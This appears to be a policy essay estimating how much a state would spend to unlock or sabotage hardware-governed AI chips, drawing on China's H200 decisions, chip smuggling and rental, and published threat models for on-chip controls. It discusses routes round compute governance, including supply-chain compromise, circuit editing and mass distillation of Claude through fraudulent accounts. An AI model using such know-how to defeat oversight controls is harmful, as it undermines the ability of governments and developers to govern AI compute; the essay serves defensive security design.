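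Smuggled chips still make up a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips provide 22% of China's AI computing power and rented chips in foreign data centres another 24%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites both figures and describes the first effects of the American rule against such rentals, which took effect on 19 November. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and its competitor Zhipu may have to delay its next model. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

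Some public money has also gone into the trade. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that Bloomberg had found loan documents for banned Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre. One lender, a leasing company wholly owned by a local government agency, lent 90 million yuan, about $13.5 million. That amount is not the price of the hardware, and a district leasing company doesn't represent Beijing. But a public body seems to have lent against chips that the United States prohibits China from having, while the central government was keeping legal ones out.

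### How scarce are Chinese-made chips?

The available evidence suggests that Chinese factories cannot supply all the AI chips the country needs, and that refusing the H200 therefore deprives it of computing power it could use. Jeffrey Kessler, an American export-control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. The stock of H200s in Hong Kong is about as large as that planned output, and the H200 is the more capable chip.

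According to a transcript that nobody has verified, DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and had 16,000, or 8% of that number. The transcript deserves little weight on its own, partly because a customer in a shortage has reason to ask for more than it needs, but it is consistent with the rise in unofficial prices.

In September, Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes an investor who explains that Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which they can afford because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. The subsidy is a direct sign that the state is willing to pay for compute, provided the chips are Chinese.

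### Why did Beijing ration the H200?

Beijing must have had an active reason to refuse the chips. The simplest explanation, that it puts a modest value on extra computing power in the next few years, isn't enough, because the companies were spending their own money. A government that merely didn't care much about compute would have let them buy. A low value for compute only makes it easier to act on a reason to refuse.

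The best-supported reason is that Beijing values an independent supply more. Each H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get, and Huawei needs sales to fund better chips and users to help improve the software that runs on them. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July 2026 companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. It cites analysts who describe the limited approvals as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while domestic makers caught up. Beijing also wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run finished models, which weaker chips can do more easily than training. Nvidia's sudden halt in November was the kind of interruption that a planner who distrusted American supply would have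 expected.

Beijing may also fear hidden controls in American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned calls in the US Congress to put location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Chinese officials also gave cybersecurity as a reason for holding back the H200. But Chinese companies are now training models on H200s, and the authorities have not stopped firms from using smuggled Nvidia chips or renting others abroad, which would be just as easy to tamper with. These facts fit better with a narrower fear about the chips that run services for hospitals and ministries. Switching those off would stop the services, whereas switching off the chips that train models would delay China's AI development. That would give Beijing a security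 reason, as well as an industrial one, for keeping American chips out of everyday use.

Finally, Beijing may be refusing H200s as a bargaining tactic. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China badly needs to stop the series of new American export controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and Beijing can again restrict exports of the minerals that chipmakers need. Refusing H200s seems to give it less leverage. The 25% tariff on a quarter's sales of $2.4 billion is at most about $600 million, so the refusal puts little pressure on the US Treasury. It hurts Nvidia more, but Nvidia already wanted looser rules. Beijing might have been holding out for better chips, but Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and no large approval followed.

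| What happened | Explanation it favours most | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing held back chips that companies would have paid for | Independent supply | Modest value of compute, on its own |
| It allowed limited purchases for training and steered other work to Chinese chips | Independent supply | A general fear of hidden controls |
| It cut its planned total from over 400,000 to perhaps under 200,000 while demand grew | Independent supply | Bargaining, since no American concession explains the change |
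| It questioned Nvidia about back doors | Hidden controls | None, since the accusation cost little |
| Companies kept using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips | Modest effort to keep American chips out altogether | A general fear of hidden controls |
| It threatened to retaliate when Washington restricted rentals | Bargaining | Modest value of compute |

The desire for an independent supply explains the most, and some fear of controls probably strengthens that desire. The facts don't fit a government that thinks a decisive race is imminent and that the outcome depends on having as many chips as possible this year.

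The formula at the start of the section shows how far that conclusion can go. On the invented figures, a chip is worth $30,000 plus $150,000 times the probability of a decisive race. Suppose Beijing thought that letting in the 600,000 chips would do $10 billion of damage to its chip industry and security, or about $16,700 a chip. Adding the $27,000 price, refusing makes sense only if a chip is worth less than $43,700, which means a probability below about 9%. If the damage were $47.5 billion, the size of China's largest state chip fund, the limit would be about 51%. It therefore looks implausible that Beijing is nearly certain of a decisive race, but it could plausibly see a substantial minority chance of one. The true limit is also higher than these figures suggest, because Beijing delayed the chips rather than sending them back, so it lost perhaps a year of their use and could still change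 its mind.

### A state that refuses governed chips has nothing to break

If Beijing turned down chips because it suspected hidden controls, it would have a much stronger reason to turn down governed chips, whose controls are public. It might then never own many of them, and a state that owns none would spend nothing on attacking their controls, however strongly it believes in a race.

A state could still buy governed chips because it expected to defeat the controls. If each chip sells for $27,000 and unlocking it costs another $35,000, an unlocked chip costs $62,000. A state that valued an unlocked chip at $48,700 as scarce equipment wouldn't buy, but one that valued it at $180,000 would. So if a suspicious government suddenly ordered many openly restricted chips, a designer should wonder whether the government could already unlock them.

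Governed chips can also reach China without Beijing's approval, through smugglers who would bring them in for private companies to use. Traders would then have the most immediate reason to defeat a location check, and their budget for doing so would depend on resale prices like those in the table above. The location checks now before Congress would affect these traders before they affected any ministry.

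### What Washington's price implies

The American decision can be read the same way. Selling a rival a chip for money implies that the seller expects the harm to be no greater than what it gets in return.

Suppose the United States is the leader in the invented case, with the same stake and *r* = 1. Each extra chip its rival gets costs the United States as much as the rival gains, or $180,000 if a decisive race is certain. The government's 25% share of a $27,000 chip is $6,750. If that were the only benefit, selling would make sense only if the probability of such a race were below 3.75%. Counting the whole price as a gain to the country raises the limit to 15%, though this is generous because much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan.

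Defenders of the sales would say that both limits are too low. Huang argues that a ban pushes China to build its own industry, so some of the chips Nvidia sells would replace Chinese chips rather than add to the total. If half of them did, the limits would double to 7.5% and 30%. Washington may also have received concessions in the trade talks that preceded the decision, which would raise the limits further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees with the replacement argument because he thinks China will develop its own chips regardless, and American ones only help it in the meantime. If he is right, the original limits apply.

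American policy has never treated all AI chips alike. Trump has kept Blackwell chips off the table for now, which suggests that he expects the harm from selling them to outweigh the revenue. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the American lead was "not irreversible", which fits a long competition better than a single decisive victory. When Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on 3 December, he began by saying "Nothing is more important than national security" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Taken literally, that would rule out any sale that carried a risk, but his government had approved 879,000 chips.

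The November rule is fairly weak evidence that Washington puts a high value on denying China compute. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, but Kress said that it would have no effect on total revenue, since other customers were already waiting for the chips. When demand exceeds supply, a seller loses almost nothing by turning a buyer away, so the rule reveals little about how much Washington would pay to keep chips from China when chips are plentiful.

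### How much public money goes into AI and chips

Direct spending is a clearer measure of what a state will give up, because the money could have gone elsewhere. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. In 2025 Bank of America forecast that Chinese government bodies would invest up to 400 billion yuan in AI that year, including data centres. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research, mostly over five years, not counting tax credits.

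The table spreads the two chip programmes evenly over five years and compares each with annual output and defence spending in about 2025. China's official defence budget was 1.78 trillion yuan that year, but outside estimates of its military spending are higher, so the Chinese percentages in the last column are probably too high.

| Programme | Money per year | Share of national output | Share of defence spending |
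|---|---|---|---|
| China's third chip fund | 69 billion yuan | 0.05% | 4% |
| China's government AI investment, 2025 forecast | 400 billion yuan | 0.3% | 22% |
| US CHIPS Act | $10.5 billion | 0.03% | 1% |

The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. China's forecast AI investment is close to that share, so the H200 case isn't enough to conclude that Beijing doesn't take AI seriously. But that investment includes ordinary data centres and local projects that a government would also build if it regarded AI as a normal technology.

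China could easily have afforded the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so a lack of money doesn't explain the refusal. At Nvidia's price, they would cost about $16 billion, less than a third of the forecast for a single year.

### What companies would pay and what the state would pay

Most of the large sums in this market come from private companies. Companies placed the reported order for 2 million H200s, and in 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These buyers expect to earn the money back from customers. Nobody pays ByteDance for improving China's position against the United States, so the price it will pay for chips doesn't include whatever the state thinks that position is worth.

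Private prices can also exceed what the state would pay. A company that must serve its users this month may pay $112,500 for a chip, while a government that can order a company to hand over its chips need not pay the market price. For these reasons an analyst should keep two figures. The unofficial price shows what a trader or an AI company might spend to unlock a chip. The analyst has to estimate the state's figure from its subsidies, funds and decisions to admit or refuse chips, and that figure is less certain.

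### What today's purchases cannot show about a crisis

The value a state places on a resource can change faster than its purchases show. In late 1940 a Belgian mining executive, Edgar Sengier, shipped more than 1,000 tons of rich uranium ore from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. He told American officials about it, but they showed little interest for many months. In September 1942 an officer from the Manhattan Project visited him and agreed within the hour to take all of it. An estimate of uranium's value to the US government based on its 1941 purchases would have been close to zero.

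If Beijing came to think that a decisive race had begun, it could order the chips in Hong Kong across the border within days, because they are already on Chinese territory. On the invented figures, raising the chance of such a race from 5% to 50% increases the value of a chip from $37,500 to $105,000. A blockade of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, could increase it further by cutting off other supplies, and might leave no market price to observe.

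Today's purchases also cover only the chips that people can see. Armed forces and intelligence services buy some of their computing power in secret.

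## From the value of compute to a budget for attacking chips

At $180,000 a chip, State A's 100,000 locked chips would be worth $18 billion once unlocked. State A might spend less than that to unlock them, because it might be able to get the same compute more cheaply or might not have the money.

### The smallest of three sums

The attack budget can't sensibly exceed the smallest of these:

- the value of the unlocked chips
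- the cost of the cheapest substitute route to the same compute in the same time
- the money A can spend

If A spends more on an attack than the chips are worth to it, it ends up worse off even if the attack succeeds. If it spends more than a substitute costs, it wastes the difference, however much it values the chips. A's belief about AI directly affects only the value of the chips to A. The cost of a substitute depends on sellers and export controls.

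Suppose A can raise $500 billion, the cap in an earlier example, and can buy equivalent uncontrolled chips for $50,000 each. Replacing the locked chips would cost $5 billion, so the budget falls from $18 billion to $5 billion. If nobody will sell A any chips, the budget returns to $18 billion.

| A's situation | Value of 100,000 chips | Cheapest substitute | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a decisive race, no other source | $18 billion | None | $18 billion |
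| Certain of a decisive race, equivalents at $50,000 | $18 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% chance of a decisive race, equivalents at $50,000 | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10% chance of a decisive race, no other source | $4.5 billion | None | $4.5 billion |

The $500 billion limit makes no difference in any of these cases. The substitute matters only if A values the chips at more than the substitute costs, so an analyst who thinks A doubts the race does not need to price substitutes. The $5 billion figure also assumes that sellers could supply another 100,000 chips beyond what A already plans to buy.

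### What delay takes off

An attack takes time, and A may not have much. Suppose A expects the race to end in 24 months and values each month of chip use equally. If the attack succeeds after 12 months, the chips do half as much work, which is worth $9 billion. The cost of the substitute also halves, because 50,000 bought chips running from the start would do as much as 100,000 that A unlocks halfway through.

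| Months until the attack works | Value of the chips | Cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18 billion | $5 billion |
| 6 | $13.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 12 | $9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 18 | $4.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

Chips that A unlocks after the race has ended could still do ordinary work. By the earlier figures for a chip as a piece of equipment, each chip's earnings from the third year onwards are worth about $11,000 today, or $1.1 billion for all 100,000.

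The substitute must also arrive in time. A new chip factory that opens in four years does not limit what A would pay for compute this year.

Delay matters even more if leads are short. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If a state would match its rival's latest model in seven months anyway, more compute for that task can save it at most seven months. An attack on its chips that takes 18 months would help only with later models.

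### Renting compute abroad

China gets more American computing power by renting it than through any other channel, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing went to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers, which would be 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

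At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost A about $2.2 billion for a year. If the race ended within that year, renting would be a very cheap alternative to breaking the locks. Unlocked chips would keep earning money after that year, adding about $1.8 billion on the earlier figures, so the ceiling on the attack budget would be about $4 billion.

Washington is now trying to close this route. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later starts renting them out in this way.

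*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips and reports that operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. A would need more than 130 times the threshold.

The rule is interim and may change, and the Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027. A law would be harder to reverse, and the House has already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*).

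If A could no longer rent at all, its budget would rise only to the level set by the next cheapest route. With chips still available at $50,000, it would rise from about $4 billion to $5 billion. It would reach $18 billion only if every other route closed too.

### Imitation, efficiency and theft

A state can also try to do more with the chips it already has, and imitation is probably the cheapest way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. 80,000 Hours cites a later Anthropic accusation that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. At an assumed $1 a message, those messages would have cost $151 million, less than 1% of $18 billion.

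How much compute distillation replaces is in dispute. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. It also puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, when researchers would expect 13 months from computing power alone. It attributes the whole difference to distillation and none of it to good engineering or better data.

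American officials mostly agree with the high estimate. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says it makes developing a frontier model faster and cheaper. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*). Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks training on a rival's answers gives a new model a very good start in learning to reason but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

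Suppose the high estimate is right and each of A's 5 million chips counts as four. In the Tullock contest with *r* = 1, A's chance of winning rises from 10% to about 31%, which is worth $2.1 trillion. One more chip is then worth about $426,000 to A instead of $180,000, because it also counts as four. So imitation is a much better buy than unlocking chips, but it also raises the value of unlocking them for a state this far behind.

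That result assumes that copying helps A win. A copy arrives after the original, so copying may only keep A close enough to prevent its rival's lead from becoming permanent. In that case the contest has a smaller prize, and extra chips are worth less.

More efficient training has a similar effect. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, so a follower that waits needs fewer chips to match an existing model. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The title's estimate is 60-fold, the estimates for several levels of ability are 16- to 26-fold, and one participant considers threefold too low. At threefold, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year from now. At 16-fold, it would need about 6,000. These savings apply only to catching up, and if the rival makes the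 same discoveries, the odds in the contest don't change.

Stealing a model would save A the cost of training it, though A would still need chips to run it. Delaney notes that if the follower can still steal models late in a runaway acceleration, nobody may ever build a large lead. Theft also gets harder the more a state does it. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay that models attacks on rival AI projects, predicts that after a few high-profile incidents, companies will isolate their most sensitive computers and screen their staff more carefully.

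A higher stake raises the value of all these routes by the same proportion, so it gives A no reason to move money towards breaking chips. Whether breaking chips gets a larger share of the budget depends on which routes can still make good use of more money.

### Slowing the rival down

A can also improve its odds by reducing its rival's computing power. Unlocking 100,000 chips raises A's own compute by 2%. Disabling just under 2% of the rival's 45 million chips, about 880,000, would improve A's odds by the same amount, as would idling all of the rival's chips for about a week in the year. If A could do either for less than $5 billion, sabotage would be cheaper than buying chips.

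Delaney breaks the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, into three claims. He thinks it 70% likely that China expects to be disempowered, 60% likely that China would then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for all three.

Physical attacks look like a poor investment. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates how long it would take a country to recover from losing its chips. Destroying as much as 90% of them delays progress surprisingly little, because each year adds more computing power than the year before. Destroying chip factories causes up to almost ten times the delay, but only if it happens early, before anyone has clear evidence of danger. The victim could also give 90% of its remaining compute to its best laboratory,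 which nearly cancels the delay in several scenarios. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack gained more than three years, and the attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. The model includes only losses of compute and assumes that AI research speeds itself up, so it would understate the delay if progress depended more on hardware.

Critics also doubt whether the threat would deter anyone. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the lines a rival must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop progress. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and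 could sabotage it.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to Hendrycks's critics, arguing that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. If so, a state doesn't have to believe in a decisive race or in deterrence to fund sabotage. Part of the sabotage budget may already exist, and a chip-breaking project would have to compete with existing sabotage work for staff.

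The comparison in dollars leaves out retaliation. Sabotage may cost little and still start a war, while a state that unlocks chips on its own soil mainly risks losing future supplies. A cautious government might therefore choose to unlock its chips even if a cyberattack with the same effect on the odds would cost much less.

### What money cannot quickly buy

To attack well-protected chips, a state needs people with the right skills and laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes states from lesser attackers by their access to specialised failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers take chips apart to find out why they don't work. Chipmakers need such laboratories for their own products, so a country trying to build up its chip industry already has another use for them.

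The limit on people can be tighter than any of the three sums. Suppose A can set up teams at $100 million each, and each has a one in five chance of finding a method within a year. Allowing for the year's delay, a method is worth $9 billion if A has no other source of chips. The first team adds $1.8 billion in expected value. The 13th adds only $124 million, because at least one of the other 12 will probably succeed anyway, and the 14th adds $99 million, less than its $100 million cost. So A funds 13 teams for $1.3 billion and has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

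| | Teams worth funding | Total cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other source of chips | 13 | $1.3 billion | 95% |
| Equivalents at $50,000 | 8 | $0.8 billion | 83% |
| Specialists for only five teams | 5 | $0.5 billion | 67% |

A would pay up to $9 billion for a method certain to arrive in a year, but it budgets only $1.3 billion to search for one. If it has specialists for only five teams, it spends $500 million, and would do so even if the chips were worth ten times as much. More money could train more specialists, but probably not within the year.

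The calculation treats the teams as independent, but they might all fail for the same reason, such as a sound chip design. Later teams would then add much less than these figures suggest.

Sometimes more money does shorten an attack. A might be able to pay for a flaw that somebody else has already found, or for help from an insider at the manufacturer. The attacker's shortage of engineers therefore does little to protect a chip whose security depends on one secret.

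### One success that opens every chip

Suppose a method requires laboratory work on every chip and a laboratory can process ten a day. One laboratory would unlock about 3,650 chips in a year, worth at most $660 million to A even at $180,000 each. Processing all 100,000 in a year would take 28 laboratories.

A method that works on every chip after one success removes that limit, and it also works on chips A doesn't have yet. If A expects to hold a million locked chips during the method's useful life, unlocking them would raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 11.8%, which is worth $176 billion. If A could instead buy a million equivalent chips for $50,000 each, the most it could justify paying for the method would be $50 billion. Both figures are about ten times those for 100,000 chips, so A could justify paying about ten times as much.

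*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious danger from states. In such a compromise, an attacker adds a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, and it spreads through a whole production run. The maker may not be able to repair it with an update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), warns that insecure AI chips may need replacing and lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip controls. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion.

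A would have to hide its success, because the supplier could stop further deliveries if it found out. A might therefore unlock only some of its chips or use them only in secret, and either choice would lower the return on the method.

A could also use a general method of breaking chip controls to disable a rival's chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) requires that nobody be able to use a chip's security features to block its rightful owner. Suppose the rival's chips carry the same controls as A's, and breaking them lets A switch off 2% of the rival's chips for the length of the race. That would be worth about as much to A as unlocking its own 100,000 chips, so a designer who counts only the chips A owns could underestimate A's budget for an attack by half.

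### When the budget reaches the state's limit

The budget can rise to everything the state can spend, but only under unusual conditions. Suppose A is certain that the race is decisive, the contest is sharp (*r* = 4), A and its rival each have 25 million usable chips, and A can't get more from anyone else. If A also holds 1.3 million locked chips, unlocking them would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which is worth about $505 billion. A can raise only $500 billion, so its budget would be that full amount.

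Changing any one of those conditions lowers the budget a great deal.

| Change | Attack budget for 1.3 million chips |
|---|---|
| None | $500 billion, all that A can raise |
| A gives a decisive race a 10% chance | $86 billion |
| A has 5 million chips against 45 million | $39 billion, the chips' value for ordinary work |
| A can buy equivalents at $50,000 | $65 billion |

These are large sums, but each is less than a fifth of the limit. They also assume that the attack succeeds at once.

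China is not close to parity now. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, compared with nine times in the invented case. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China also still has other sources of chips, including its own factories. Its attack budget might jump if those sources close while the gap is narrowing, so analysts should watch for the two happening together.

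### Would a desperate state fund every route at once?

The best argument against the three-way limit is that a desperate state funds every route, not just the cheapest, because it can't tell which will work and doesn't have time to wait. In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project didn't know which way of making bomb material would succeed, so they built plants for several. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which expressed the view that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. A government that thinks this way will keep attacking locked chips even if smuggled ones are cheaper.

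Uncertainty about substitutes does raise the budget. Suppose A can order chips at $50,000 but sees a 30% chance that the supply will stop before they arrive. Breaking its own chips is then worth

0.7 × $5 billion + 0.3 × $18 billion = $8.9 billion.

In one such interruption, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

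Beyond that, whether the objection is right depends on what A runs out of. Suppose it runs out of money. With $500 billion, it can buy 10 million chips at $50,000 each, and the next chip is still worth $125,000 to it. But every $1 billion it moves to the attack means it buys 20,000 fewer chips, so paying more than $50,000 to unlock each chip leaves it with less compute. The price of buying a chip therefore still limits the attack budget, however much A values more compute.

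Now suppose sellers have only 200,000 chips. A buys them all for $10 billion and still has $490 billion. An unlocked chip is worth about $179,000, almost as much as before, and A can't buy any more chips by the cheaper route. Its attack budget goes back to about $18 billion. So a desperate state does fund every route, and the price of a substitute limits its attack budget only while more of the substitute is for sale.

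If such a state also expected sabotage, it would want to spend money on protecting its own data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take years. Funding every route at once would also spread the same specialists across chip-breaking, cyberattacks and the domestic chip industry. A country with enough specialists for five chip-breaking teams might have enough for only two if it did everything else as well, which would lower the chance of success from 67% to 36%.

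Desperation might not increase spending on chips. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* suggests that a Chinese government under this kind of pressure could instead seek an agreement with the United States to slow down, or listen to advisers who think AI is important but not an existential danger.

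## Choosing the attacker budget in a chip's security specification

Before engineers can design a lock for an AI chip, someone has to decide how much money and skill to assume an attacker has. For State A's 100,000 locked chips, the budgets calculated so far range from $4.5 billion to $18 billion, depending on what A believes about AI and what other chips it can get. Published threat models either assume a much smaller budget or don't specify one.

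### What published threat models assume

The most detailed grading of attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attacks into five grades by the resources behind them. The report draws on expert advice about how to stop thieves from copying an AI model's trained parameters.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation, at most |
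|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

These sums leave out much of what an attack uses. At grade 4, $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each a year, which would cover little beyond salaries. The state supplies the rest from infrastructure it already has. Nevo and colleagues warn that one more attack therefore costs a state much less than developing the full capability. Likewise, if developing a way to defeat a chip's controls takes $2 billion of laboratories, training and experiments, but A's chip industry has already paid for $1.5 billion of that, A needs only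 another $500 million. A specification that lists $2 billion would then overstate the protection fourfold.

The grades also describe attackers who have to get into someone else's company without being noticed. A state that attacks its own chips has to do neither. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated a grade 5 operation's chance of getting through physical hardware protection at 3, and a grade 4 operation's at 2. A state that owns the chips should do better than either, but how much better is unclear because the experts agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones.

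Nevo and colleagues illustrate the scale of state hacking with the Pentagon's 2020 allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and an alleged $400–800 million for North Korea. These figures indicate what a state can afford, but a chip designer also needs to know how much spending a particular prize would justify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five grades of attacker to secret research methods. It explains what protection each grade calls for and leaves each organisation to decide which attacker it needs to stop.

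James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across each chip, each of which blocks an essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging anything around them. Petrie wants to protect stocks of 10,000 chips or more. His main attacker is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, and he treats defending against a state that openly unlocks its own chips as the ambitious case. He gives no reason for choosing $1 billion and no budget for the state.

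Whether $1 billion is a sensible budget depends on the size of the stock. For 10,000 chips it is $100,000 each, more than three times the assumed market price, so no reseller would spend it. For 100,000 chips it is $10,000 each, and a reseller could justify spending more than Petrie's attacker has. The budget equals the stock's market value at about 33,000 chips. In October, a trader in mainland China was asking $112,500 per chip for a server of H200s. At that price, the two would be equal at about 9,000 chips.

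In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari sets a different standard for each of three tiers of attacker. Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some chips physically, for example by measuring a chip's power use to work out its secret keys. For both tiers, Ansari wants breaking the controls to cost more than complying with them. States can edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, and for them he requires only that an attack leave evidence inspectors can find. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

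Ansari thinks it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit thousands of chips one at a time. Whether it is depends on how much the state values an unlocked chip. If each edit cost $100,000, a state that valued a chip at $45,000 would not bother, but one that valued it at $180,000 would, if it had enough laboratories. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for protection against power measurements. There seems to be room for larger circuits. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of his circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100, so the same number of circuits ten times the size would take up about 5%.

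Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, set a higher security target. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wanted the enclosure to resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries", but were still uncertain how much security engineers could achieve.

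*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attackers. A company that cheats a domestic regulator has to rely on a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, while one that openly breaks it might use thousands and need to unlock thousands or millions of chips. Seals that show tampering are enough to discourage secret cheating, but a state that breaks the treaty openly has no need to hide the evidence, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

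O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for protection "potentially up to and including state-level actors" in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They recognise that powerful AI could give some actors a strong incentive to evade the controls, but they don't put a monetary value on that incentive.

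| Work | Strongest attacker | Money | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | A state's top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | 1,000 | Expert consultation |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | A state unlocking chips openly | $1 billion for the non-state project, no figure for the state | Not given | None given |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | A state with chip-analysis laboratories | Not given | Not given | What each tier can do technically |
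| Petrie and Aarne | A state openly breaking a treaty | Not given | Thousands | What each situation allows |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Potentially a state | Not given | Not given | A strong incentive, not priced |

None of these works bases its attacker's budget on the value of compute. Petrie and Aarne come closest, with the rule that circumvention should cost most actors more than they gain from it in most circumstances. To apply this rule, a designer needs to estimate the gain.

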